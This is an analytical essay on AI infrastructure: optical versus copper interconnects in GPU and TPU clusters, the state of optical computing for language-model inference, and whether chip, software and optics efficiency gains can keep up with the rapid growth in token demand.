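Over short distances, copper is cheaper than light and uses less power, so Nvidia has tried to fit more GPUs within copper's reach. Kyber, a rack planned for the Rubin Ultra chip, would hold 144 GPUs. Connecting them would take more than 20,000 cables, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, so Nvidia designed a rigid 78-layer circuit board that the servers and switches plug into. Supply was another reason to avoid light. Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to need tens of millions of optical connections, more than suppliers could deliver in 2027.

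In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that difficulties making Kyber's circuit board had delayed the rack by more than a year, to 2028. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that Nvidia had also worked on a stopgap that placed two existing racks back to back, but cancelled it after customers objected. SemiAnalysis also expected delays or small volumes for a third design, a 576-GPU system with copper links inside each of its eight racks and co-packaged optics between them.

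Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reports that Nvidia denied Kyber was late and said its roadmap had not changed. In November Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that co-packaged optics was on schedule. Her statement is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast that optical scale-up switches will arrive only with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that Nvidia plans to raise a rack's scale-up bandwidth from about 130 terabytes a second for Blackwell to more than 1,000 for Feynman.

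Nvidia is also working on a later design that moves the optical engines even closer to the processors. In October it presented a prototype with the optical engines on the interposer, the slice of silicon that connects the chips inside a package. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) describes the design as a way to fit more bandwidth into the same space with less power.

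### Plans at Amazon, Broadcom and their suppliers

Amazon may adopt optical scale-up links sooner. Its Trainium4 chip is due in the second half of 2027 and will work in groups of up to 1,152 chips, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A group that large would probably need light for at least some of its links, because copper reaches only to the next rack. In January, Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4 to use technology from Celestial AI, an optics start-up that hoped to reach $1 billion in annualized sales by the end of 2028. They believed Celestial's forecast depended mainly on Trainium4. If so, the optical links may not arrive in large volumes until well after the chip's launch.

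Broadcom shipped co-packaged switches before Nvidia did, but in very small numbers. Its older method of making the optical engines doesn't work for lanes faster than 100 gigabits a second, because the electrical connections between the optical and electronic chips weaken the signal too much. Broadcom plans to make the engines for its future switches and its customers' accelerators with COUPE, a process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. COUPE, which Nvidia also uses, shortens the connections by stacking the electronic chip directly on the optical one.

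### Google's mirrors

Nvidia's scale-up networks "run entirely on copper", as Patel and colleagues write of scale-up networks in general, but Google's do not. Since the fourth TPU generation, Google has joined blocks of 64 TPUs with optical circuit switches. Arrays of tiny mirrors inside these switches tilt to steer the beam from one fibre into another, so the data crosses the switch without being converted into electricity.

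An electronic switch would need a converter where the light enters and another where it leaves. By Meta's figures for plug-in modules, the pair would draw 30 watts for every 800 gigabits a second. The mirrors need no converters, and they don't have to be replaced when the data rate rises. But they can't read the address on a message, and they take far longer to move than a message takes to pass. Google therefore sets the paths before a job starts and leaves them in place. If a block of chips fails, the mirrors can connect a spare without anyone moving a cable.

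Google's network layout also keeps the number of optical links low. Each TPU has six connections, so a block of four by four by four chips has 384, counting each link between two chips in the block twice. Only the 96 on the block's outer faces leave it and need to be optical. Nvidia's design sends all traffic through central switches, so spreading its GPUs over many racks would require much more optical bandwidth.

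Google's system works with plug-in modules at the ends of the fibres, so large groups of chips don't need co-packaged optics. The disadvantage is that data travels longer routes through the torus. Other companies can also buy optical circuit switches from Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and optical parts, according to movetheneedle.news' *Marvell agrees $115 billion Lumentum acquisition to expand AI connectivity* (2026).

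### Reliability and repair

Patel and colleagues report that an AI cluster with close to a million optical links can have dozens of interruptions a day. Manufacturers find nothing wrong with 80 per cent of the modules that customers return after a failed link, which suggests that many failures have other causes, such as dirty connectors or marginal signals. Co-packaged optics has fewer connectors, and the factory tests the whole path before delivery.

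Meta has published the best evidence on whether this makes links more reliable. It ran 15 of Broadcom's switches, each with 128 ports of 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days per switch. During the first four million port-hours, no link had an error that the system couldn't correct. Meta reported one failure per 2.6 million port-hours over the full test, compared with one per 0.5 to 1 million for plug-in modules.

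The average implies only about six failures. With so few, the true average time between failures could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 million to 6.8 million port-hours, assuming the failures were independent. Even the low end is better than the range for plug-in modules. Meta's result is roughly a three- to fivefold improvement, well short of the "up to 15x" Nvidia claims for its own switches.

Lambda's 10,368-GPU design has about 62,000 switch ports, counted at 400 gigabits a second. The cluster would have 2.7 failures a day at Meta's worldwide average for plug-in modules, one failure per 550,000 port-hours, and one about every 42 hours at a rate of one per 2.6 million port-hours. If each failure stopped a training run for ten minutes, the more reliable links would save about 1.5 per cent of the cluster's time, nearly as much as the 2 per cent saving in power.

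Inference would gain less, because operators usually run many copies of a model and a broken scale-out link affects only some of them. Lambda argues that agents also need reliable links because a long task can't easily resume after an interruption. But an agent's work consists of many separate requests. If one fails, another copy of the model can often repeat it, though it has to process the context again.

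Patel and colleagues want larger tests before companies commit billions of dollars. Meta's switches ran in a laboratory, where the temperature may vary less than in a working data centre. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but a fault inside a co-packaged switch can put all 64 of its 800-gigabit ports out of service. Lasers fail most often, so designers keep them outside the package. Nvidia's switch has 18 removable laser units, each serving eight ports. The light loses power on its way from these units to the chip, so the lasers must be stronger, which makes them run hotter and wear out sooner.

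### Suppliers and the case for plug-in modules

Plug-in modules follow common standards, so a data centre can buy them from many companies and use the competition to negotiate. With co-packaged optics, the optical parts come with the switch, and few companies sell such switches. A switch maker that chooses COUPE also has to buy its optical chips from TSMC, because TSMC packages only its own. 虎嗅网 reports that the difficulty of bonding the chips together, the share that pass inspection, and a shortage of test equipment still limit output.

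Lasers are scarce too. Data centre lasers use indium phosphide, a material that silicon factories don't normally work with. Hsiao (2026) ranks them among the scarcest components in AI networking in *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom*. Early in 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum, its competitor Coherent and the chip designer Marvell, and signed multi-year purchase agreements with the two laser makers. On 2 November Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion in shares. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The purchase would give Marvell its own source of lasers, as Broadcom already has, but it wouldn't by itself increase the world's supply.

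Simpler plug-in modules, known as "linear" modules, could provide much of the power saving without these problems. They leave out the signal processor and rely on the switch chip to send a clean enough signal across the board. Patel and colleagues estimate that linear modules would cut networking power by 16 per cent in a three-layer network, or about 1.4 per cent of the cluster's total power, compared with 2 per cent for co-packaged optics. But linear modules are not yet widely used, and keeping the signal clean becomes harder as lanes get faster.

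Near-packaged optics, another compromise, places the optical engine in a socket beside the chip's package, so technicians can still remove it. The electrical path is longer than with co-packaged optics but much shorter than the route to the front panel. Huawei has chosen this approach for its Ascend 960 accelerator and Alibaba for its Panjiu AL64 system. Chinese companies dominate the market for plug-in modules, but American export controls limit their access to advanced chip packaging, so a design with a separate optical engine may suit them better than one that depends on TSMC.

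## Optical computing: calculating with light

Optical computing uses light to do part of a calculation, usually multiplying inputs by a matrix of weights, whereas optical links only move data. The multiplication can use almost no energy, but encoding the numbers in light and reading the results back out takes a significant amount. As of early December 2026, no optical processor appears to be serving large language models commercially.

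### Multiplying with lamps and pixels

Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe Microsoft's machine, which has one of the simplest designs. The brightness of each lamp in a row of tiny lamps represents one input. Suppose there are two inputs, 8 and 4, and four weights:

first output = 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 5

second output = 1 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 11

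The lamps emit 8 and 4 milliwatts. Lenses split each lamp's light equally between two pixels, one for each output. Each pixel lets through a fraction of the light equal to its weight, and a detector for each output adds up the light that reaches it.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Light from lamp 1 (4 mW per pixel) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Light from lamp 2 (2 mW per pixel) | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |
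| Detector reading | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The electronics double the readings to make up for the split, which gives 5 and 11. With 1,000 lamps and 1,000 detectors, the same arrangement would do a million multiplications at once. Brightness can't be negative, so Microsoft's machine has a second set of pixels for negative weights and subtracts their readings electronically.

Other machines use the wave nature of light. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light between two paths, delays the light in one of them and recombines the two. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves half a wavelength apart cancel. If two beams with amplitudes *a* and *b* enter, the beams that leave have amplitudes

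*a* cos θ − *b* sin θ and *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ

where the delay sets the angle θ. That is already a two-by-two matrix multiplication, and a large enough mesh of interferometers, with some elements that dim the light, can apply any matrix. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, note that interferometers are flexible but take up a lot of space. Ring-shaped filters are much smaller, but their settings drift with temperature.

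### Where the energy goes

A language model's numbers start out digital. One converter has to turn each input into an analogue signal that drives a lamp or modulator, and another has to turn each detector's reading back into digits. A matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns needs 2*N* conversions for *N*² multiplications, so a larger matrix needs fewer conversions per multiplication.

Higher precision requires more light because photons arrive at slightly random times. Halving the resulting error takes about four times as many photons, so each extra bit of precision can quadruple the light required. The converters also limit precision. Adding up 128 products of 8-bit numbers can give a 23-bit result, and a 10-bit converter would keep only the top ten bits.

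Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without these steps, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix. Light beams normally pass through each other without interacting, so most optical machines use electronics for this step. *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* explains that this makes the optical chip much simpler but requires more conversions between light and electrical signals. Some researchers are trying to avoid these conversions. Penn Engineering describes a chip that performs non-linear functions with light, and AAAS's *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025) presents an all-optical chip for generative AI.

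The weights also have to come from electronic memory. In Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing*, Yichen Shen, founder of the optical chip company Lightelligence, calls optical memory an unsolved problem and expects hybrid machines to remain for at least the next few decades. A 128 × 128 matrix holds 16,384 weights, so a model with eight billion weights would need a new set loaded about 490,000 times to process one batch of tokens.

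These costs add up to a simple energy budget:

energy per multiplication = light + (one input and one output conversion ÷ *N*) + (fetching and loading a weight ÷ *B*)

*B* is the number of tokens that use a weight before the machine replaces it. The table assumes illustrative values of 0.01 picojoules of light per multiplication, 10 for the two conversions, 40 to fetch a weight and 10 to load it into the optical matrix. The electronic chip also uses 40 picojoules to fetch a weight, plus 0.44 per multiplication, which corresponds to the 4.5 trillion operations per second per watt that Kalinin and colleagues give for the best GPUs.

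| Tokens per weight (*B*) | Electronic chip (picojoules) | Optical, 128 × 128 | Optical, 2,048 × 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.065 |
| 8,000 | 0.45 | 0.094 | 0.021 |

The light uses only 1/44 as much energy as the electronic multiplication, but because of the conversions, the smaller optical matrix never reduces energy use by more than a factor of five. When each weight is used for only one token, as in decode for a single user, the optical machine uses more energy than the electronic one.

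Besides multiplying matrices, a server spends energy on reading the stored context, running its host processors and sending data over the network. If matrix multiplication takes 60 per cent of a server's energy, eliminating that energy use would make the server at most 2.5 times as efficient. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, which announced the company's optical processor in 2025, acknowledges that moving data would limit overall efficiency even if computation used almost no energy.

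### The three machines in *Nature*

*Nature* published papers on three optical machines in 2025. None of the power figures in the table is a measurement of a whole system.

| Machine | Tasks | Matrix | Precision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | recognising images, classifying film reviews, playing Atari games | four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 78 W electrical and 1.6 W optical, for the processor |
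| Lightelligence's PACE | optimisation problems | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits on average | no figure in Liu and colleagues' review |
| Microsoft's analogue optical computer | recognising digits and clothing, fitting curves, optimisation | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 800 W, projected for a much larger machine |

Lightmatter's processor came closest to running ordinary AI models. Each block of numbers shares one scale factor, and the processor amplifies the analogue result before converting it to digital, so it loses fewer of the low-order digits. According to Liu and colleagues, it reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit electronics on a standard set of small images, without retraining. The language model it ran was BERT-tiny, which has only about four million weights.

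The processor's peak speed is 65.5 trillion operations a second at 78 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100, a 2022 GPU rated at 700 watts, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per watt. The optical processor is therefore less efficient, even without counting the power used by the two host processors in its server. A table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists its efficiency as 65.5 trillion operations per watt, but the review's text gives that number as the total speed, at 78 watts.

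PACE is built for quick answers to problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, explains that each input is either light or dark. The electronics compare each result with a threshold, turn it back into light or dark and send it round again, in cycles of three nanoseconds, until the values settle. Dumé reports that PACE is 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems on one such problem, while Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, put the advantage at two orders of magnitude. PACE's total speed is modest, because multiplying by a 64 × 64 matrix every three nanoseconds comes to 2.7 trillion operations a second, less than 1/300 of an H100's speed.

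Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analogue. Light does the multiplication, analogue electronics apply the non-linear function, and the result drives the lamps again. A round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats it until the values stop changing. This repetition also corrects some of the noise. The method works for "equilibrium" models, which use the same weights in every round so the machine doesn't have to load new ones, but today's leading language models have a different design.

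In the digit test, the optical part had 256 weights, while a digital computer handled another 12,704 in the first and last layers. Kalinin and colleagues reached 4,096 optical weights by running 16 small models in turn. They project that a machine with 100 million weights would do 500 trillion operations a second per watt, more than 100 times as many as a GPU. The projection assumes 25 optical modules and parts that run at two gigahertz, ten times the bandwidth of the lamps in their experiment. If positive and negative weights require separate modules, the machine would need 50. At four million weights per module, the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 would take at least 250,000 modules.

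### Language models and commercial status in 2026

Optical processors built at universities were still very small-scale in 2026. The one described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) has just nine inputs and three outputs, though it fits into a standard rack unit and connects to PyTorch, a common AI programming tool.

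Lumai, a company that grew out of research at Oxford, has gone furthest with language models. In April it introduced Iris Nova, a server that runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. Lumai is offering the server for evaluation and says it uses up to 90 per cent less energy than conventional designs (*A first for optical compute*, 2026). For the next two servers in the series, the company advertises a 2,048 × 2,048 optical matrix and 100 trillion operations a second per watt, at a precision equivalent to 4 or 8 bits (*Designed for the Inference Era*).

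In November the German company Q.ANT ran a language model on an AMD GPU and its own optical chip together. The optical chip performed Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, these transforms can replace a computationally intensive attention layer. Because that replacement changes the model, the demonstration is weak evidence that the chip could speed up existing models. Q.ANT plans to sell systems in the second half of 2027, according to the same article.

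Ceres, a start-up in Berkeley, raised $65 million in December for a 256 × 256 chip and claims up to 100 times the energy efficiency of electronic processors. Wheatley (2026), in *Silicon photonics startup Ceres raises $65M to accelerate AI inference*, reports that the company plans to demonstrate a running language model in March 2027 and aims for volume production in late 2028. Its chip combines 256 input signals with 256 weight signals at a grid of light detectors. Each detector adds up 1,000 products before a converter reads the total, so the chip needs only one conversion for every 1,000 multiplications.

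The converters run at about 20 megahertz, so each detector handles about 20 billion products a second. The chip would therefore need about five trillion weights a second, or five terabytes a second at 8 bits each. That is more than an H100 can read from its main memory, so the chip would have to reuse many weights from on-chip memory. The grid also applies each weight to 256 inputs at once, so decoding for a single user would leave most of the grid idle.

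Ceres advertises 250 trillion operations per second per watt and compares this with an unnamed GPU. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) points out that such a comparison is valid only if both figures use the same precision, count operations the same way and include the power used by the same components. A buyer would learn far more from the energy a whole server uses per token, compared at equal speed and answer quality.

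Lightelligence has the strongest claim to commercial use. Its *Company profile* describes PACE 2, a card with a 128 × 128 matrix, as the first use of its technology in "complex commercial models". Its listing material, quoted by Caproasia, cites the consultancy Frost & Sullivan as calling it the first company to achieve mass deployment of computing that combines light and electronics. The business appears small, however. Caixin Global's *Optical interconnect maker Lightelligence files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives 2025 revenue of 106 million yuan, 79.2 per cent of it from optical links, which leaves about 22 million yuan ($3 million) for everything else. When the shares began trading in April, an analyst told China Daily (2026) that optical computing products were still at an early stage of commercialisation.

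Lightmatter has turned to links as well. It introduced its processor as research and wrote that it was "fully committed" to connecting chips.

### The case for starting with prefill

Lumai addresses the memory problem by using light for prefill and leaving decode to electronic chips. Because prefill uses each weight for thousands of tokens, the optical machine in the energy budget above goes from being less energy-efficient than an electronic chip to being 5 to 21 times more efficient. Lightmatter adds that AI models now need less precision than they used to, in some cases only 4 bits, which reduces the resources optical computing needs. Lower precision also benefits electronic chips by making their multipliers much smaller.

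Using optical processors only for prefill at first limits how much energy they can save. Lumai claims at least 16 times better energy efficiency per inference when its servers handle prefill and silicon handles decode, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. If the decode chips are no more efficient than before, prefill must have used at least 94 per cent of the original energy. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, decode takes at least a ninth of the arithmetic. If energy use is proportional to arithmetic, even prefill that used no energy would improve efficiency ninefold at most. Longer inputs raise this limit, but most of a coding agent's input is stored context that needs no new prefill.

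ARIA, a British government research agency, is installing Lumai's Iris servers in a commercial data centre to test the company's claims. Researchers will run real workloads on them alongside conventional systems. ARIA's David Lewis called Lumai's technology "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated" and said the laboratory would test it openly and independently.

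## Whether efficiency gains keep up with demand

Even an optical processor that worked as advertised would enter a market where token use multiplies several-fold a year, so a saving that looks large on a data sheet may cover only a few months of growth. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the growth in token use with the growth in chips and concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near. With figures published since then, the argument runs as follows:

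1. At today's prices, demand for tokens from a model of a given size grows 7- to 10-fold a year.
2. The world's capacity to run such a model grows 2.5- to 4.6-fold a year.
3. Nothing else closes the gap.
4. Prices therefore rise, or providers ration use.

A shortage begins only when demand has used up the spare capacity, and on paper there was plenty. The Blackwell racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could process about 180 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 and short requests, counting input and output, while the whole world used about five billion. If demand grows 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, a 36-fold surplus lasts

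ln 36 ÷ ln (10 ÷ 3.4) = 3.3 years

so the crunch would come in 2029. Yet by February 2026 cloud companies had no H100s left to rent without a contract.

The surplus is much smaller under less favorable assumptions. If research and training take half the computing, as at OpenAI, it is 18-fold. Frontier models also cost more to run than Kimi. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot charges for Kimi's, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost. A GPT-5.5 token would then cost about 3.75 times as much to produce. If every token cost that much, the surplus would fall to fivefold, and if traffic at the busiest hour were also twice the average (an illustrative figure), it would fall to 2.4-fold. Demand would use that up in about ten months. This estimate is too pessimistic because many tokens come from models much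 smaller than GPT-5.5, but with the same growth rates it puts the shortage more than two years earlier.

### Where growth in supply comes from

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grows about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI, and the performance that a dollar buys grows 49 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the growth in new computing power:

1.70 (spending) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) = 2.5

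Epoch AI finds the same 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. This agreement is closer than the inputs justify, because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and Epoch AI's confidence interval for performance per dollar runs from 2.3 to 2.8.

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 57 per cent of this growth and better hardware for 43 per cent. If spending stopped rising after 2026, the computing power bought each year would grow by only 49 per cent annually. The total installed would still grow about 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, because each year's purchases would be large compared with the chips already in place. If companies tried to match 10-fold growth in demand by buying hardware alone, their spending would have to rise 6.7-fold a year, from roughly $700 billion in 2026 to $4.7 trillion in 2027.

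The low end of the 2.5- to 4.6-fold range describes newly sold chips. The high end is Li's estimate for agents, which includes a temporary boost from the changing mix of chips. About threefold is a reasonable middle figure for a forecast of several years.

Longer requests can cancel that growth. When the typical input rises from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the world's output-token capacity falls by 70 per cent, which cancels about a year of growth at 3.4-fold a year. The combined total of input and output tokens falls by only 13 per cent. Google's token totals very likely include input, so comparing their growth with a capacity figure for output alone would exaggerate the shortage.

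### Tokens that people have already used

Tokens have to be produced before they can be used, so if the number served grew 10-fold in a year, supply did too. Anyone who argues that there is a shortage has to explain where the extra supply came from. By Epoch AI's May estimate, chips account for a factor of 3.4, which leaves a factor of about 2.9 to be explained by other things.

Some of the remainder may come from using idle chips and from moving hardware from training to inference, but neither can continue for long. Agents that reread stored context also add many tokens with little extra computation. Smaller models and better software probably supplied much of the rest. In the same article, Epoch AI says that efficiency gains have arguably made the fast growth in tokens possible.

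Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.2-fold a year at a fixed level of ability, is large enough to fill the gap:

1.70 (spending) × 1.49 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) = 8.1

That is between the 6.7-fold growth in Google's tokens and the 10-fold growth in Exponential View's worldwide estimate. The match is loose, since uncertainty about algorithms alone puts the figure anywhere from 3.9-fold to 17-fold. The efficiency estimate also counts shorter answers as progress, though they make a task cheaper without adding tokens. Even so, the claim that nothing else closes the gap looks wrong for customers who are satisfied with what today's models can do.

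Many customers want better models, not last year's quality with less computation. On OpenRouter, a new frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because customers move to newer models from rival developers, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A frontier model's share of tokens halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but doesn't decline for translation. A translation service can get last year's quality from a smaller model, which frees some chips. Programmers, who account for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, tend to use efficiency gains to run better models instead.

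Customers who move to better models may save nothing per task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, prices fell about 10 per cent a year for the same model and about 52 per cent a year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' use of more tokens outweighed the lower price per token. This is consistent with the much faster fall that Gundlach and colleagues found, because they followed the models that offered the best value at each score.

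Zhu's estimate of how fast quality-adjusted prices are falling is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate of decline shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the measured 0.73. A forecast that relies on any single index of quality-adjusted prices is subject to the same uncertainty.

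Most AI use in late 2025 still involved models well below the frontier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked OpenRouter's tokens by the measured ability of the model that produced them. The median token came from a model scoring 0.44 and the token at the 90th percentile from one scoring about 0.6, when the best model scored above 0.7. Providers could therefore move a lot of ordinary traffic to smaller models without much loss and keep their largest models for work such as programming. Epoch AI expects them to do this in a compute shortage. How much demand the hardware can meet depends heavily on which models it runs, and Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist assumes that they run on cheap models.

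### How many months a gain buys

An efficiency gain can also be measured by the time that demand takes to use it up:

months bought = 12 × ln (gain) ÷ ln (yearly growth in demand)

The table applies this to the gains from chips, software and optics in earlier sections. A gain of 1.5 means the same money or power produces 1.5 times as many tokens.

| Improvement | Gain | If demand grows 10-fold a year | If it grows 6.7-fold |
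|---|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged optics, saving 4% of a cluster's power | 1.04 | 6 days | 8 days |
| Ironwood instead of a B200, at 100 tokens a second per user | 1.23 | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
| A chip 1.5 times as cost-effective | 1.5 | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |
| TPU 8i instead of Ironwood, as Google claims | 1.8 | 3.1 months | 3.7 months |
| Speculative decoding, at best | 2 | 3.6 months | 4.4 months |
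| Light that multiplies matrices for free, saving 60% of a server's energy | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Groups of 576 chips instead of 72, for a very large, fast model | 6.8 | 10 months | 12 months |

These times assume that the whole stock of chips improves at once. Better software can come close to that, but a better chip only affects new purchases. If chips bought in 2026 make up five-eighths of the stock at the end of the year, making them 1.5 times as productive raises total capacity by 31 per cent. If demand grows 10-fold a year, that covers six weeks of growth instead of nine.

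Every gain in the table happens once. Optics offset six days of demand growth, but demand then keeps growing as before, and the operator can't install the same optics again. To keep up indefinitely, improvements have to offset 12 months of demand growth every year. If demand grows 10-fold a year, the yearly rise in spending offsets 2.8 months, better performance per dollar 2.1 and algorithms 6.1, or nearly 11 in total. If demand grows 6.7-fold, the same three offset about 13. So at a fixed level of ability, the improvements come close to matching demand growth, but more than half of their contribution comes from algorithms, the least certain of the three.

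This calculation already includes repeated chip generations. An 80 per cent gain every 18 months is 48 per cent a year, almost exactly the measured trend in performance per dollar, so adding TPU 8i on top of the trend would count the same progress twice. If gains of 80 per cent came every year instead, and spending still rose 70 per cent, new computing power would grow 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Demand growing 6.7-fold would still exceed that without software gains.

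Optical scale-up groups bring a much larger gain for some models, but that gain is hard to repeat. The 6.8-fold gain in the table comes from reading the weights of a very large model faster. At 576 chips, reading them takes only 1.1 of the 10 milliseconds available for each token, so another eightfold increase, to 4,608 chips, could raise the number of users per chip by only 11 per cent. That would offset 16 days of demand growth at 10-fold a year. Another large gain would require larger models, which need more hardware for each token.

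### Cheaper tokens and the rebound effect

Efficiency also affects demand, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Price elasticity measures how much more. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, then

use = constant × price^(−*e*)

and the effect of a tenfold fall in price depends on *e*:

| Elasticity | Use after the price falls tenfold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
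| 0.5 | 3.2 times | down 68% |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 13 times | up 29% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The effect on hardware depends on why the price fell. If software or a smaller model cut the computing per token tenfold, the hardware needed changes in the same proportion as spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, the provider needs 68 per cent fewer chips, compared with 90 per cent fewer if use stayed the same. This difference is called the rebound effect. Above an elasticity of 1, the rebound is larger than the saving and the provider needs more chips than before, which is known as the Jevons paradox. If the price fell because chips became cheaper, each token still takes the same amount of computing, so computing power has to grow as fast as use, whatever the elasticity.

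*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a loop. Cheaper serving makes new kinds of agents worthwhile, and their traffic leads engineers to make further improvements, such as separating prefill from decode or sending each request to a machine that already holds its context. The paper correctly calls falling prices and rising use "consistent with" a Jevons-like rebound, but much the same pattern would appear if the elasticity were 0.5 and more people were learning to use AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers need price changes unrelated to the market's general growth.

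Demirer and colleagues looked for such changes among open models on OpenRouter, where several companies host the same model at different prices. They related each host's daily tokens to its price, speed, waiting time and maximum input length, using 32,539 observations. Comparing across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11. Its standard error was 0.22, so the data are consistent with a true value from about 0.7 to 1.5.

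This elasticity is for one host's offer of one model, and it is larger than the elasticity for the whole market. Suppose a host cuts its price by 10 per cent and gains 11 tokens for every 100 it served before. If eight of the 11 came from customers who left other hosts, only three are new use. OpenRouter's software can pick the cheapest host automatically, so some of the measured response involves no decision by a customer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

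Demand could respond differently to prices in the long run, because studies of day-to-day price changes miss uses that begin only below a certain price. Suppose an agent checks a contract for $2 and each check saves a company $1.50. The company buys no checks at $2, or at $1.80 after a 10 per cent cut, so a study of that cut would find no response. At $1.40, the company checks all 10,000 of its contracts. Companies also need months to redesign their work around a new tool. And the largest falls in quality-adjusted prices come from new models, which a comparison between hosts of an existing model excludes.

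The size of this response matters for the claim that demand grows 7- to 10-fold at today's prices. Those figures are growth in tokens served, over a period when prices were falling. If Google's customers responded to the 3.3-fold yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measured, the part of its 6.7-fold growth that would have happened at fixed prices is

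6.7 ÷ 3.3^*e*

or 3.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.8-fold with 1.11. The calculation combines one company's tokens with prices from a different market, and it leaves out demand that Google couldn't serve. It is still enough to expose a tension in the shortage argument. If efficiency really stopped improving, prices would stop falling, and demand would then grow more slowly than it has. A forecaster can't combine past growth in token use with a future in which nothing gets more efficient.

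Elasticity also determines how far prices must rise to close a gap:

price rise = (demand ÷ supply)^(1 ÷ *e*)

If demand grows 10-fold in a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand outgrows capacity by a factor of 2.9. Closing that gap through price alone would take a 2.6-fold price rise if the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, or an 8.7-fold rise if it is 0.5. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by only about a quarter between early 2025 and April 2026. Prices in long contracts adjust slowly, and usage limits relieved some of the pressure on prices, but rents should still have risen far more if nothing else had closed the gap.

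### Usage limits, rents and unsold servers

Most subscription prices have stayed the same, though providers have added more expensive plans, such as the $200 ChatGPT Pro alongside the $20 Plus. A provider that runs short of compute therefore tends to reduce what subscribers get. If it cuts a quota by a third, someone who uses the whole quota pays 50 per cent more per token, but price indexes built from posted prices don't record the increase.

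A usage limit on its own is weak evidence of scarcity. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another request, so a provider has a reason to restrain heavy users even when it has idle chips. Google's removal of its better models from free accounts in October could be a response to a chip shortage or a way to sell subscriptions. Anthropic's lower quotas at peak hours and rewards for off-peak use are more informative because they depend on how busy the machines are, but there could still be spare capacity at night. If demand is 120 per cent of capacity for six hours and 60 per cent for the other eighteen, users hit limits every day even though demand averages 75 per cent of capacity.

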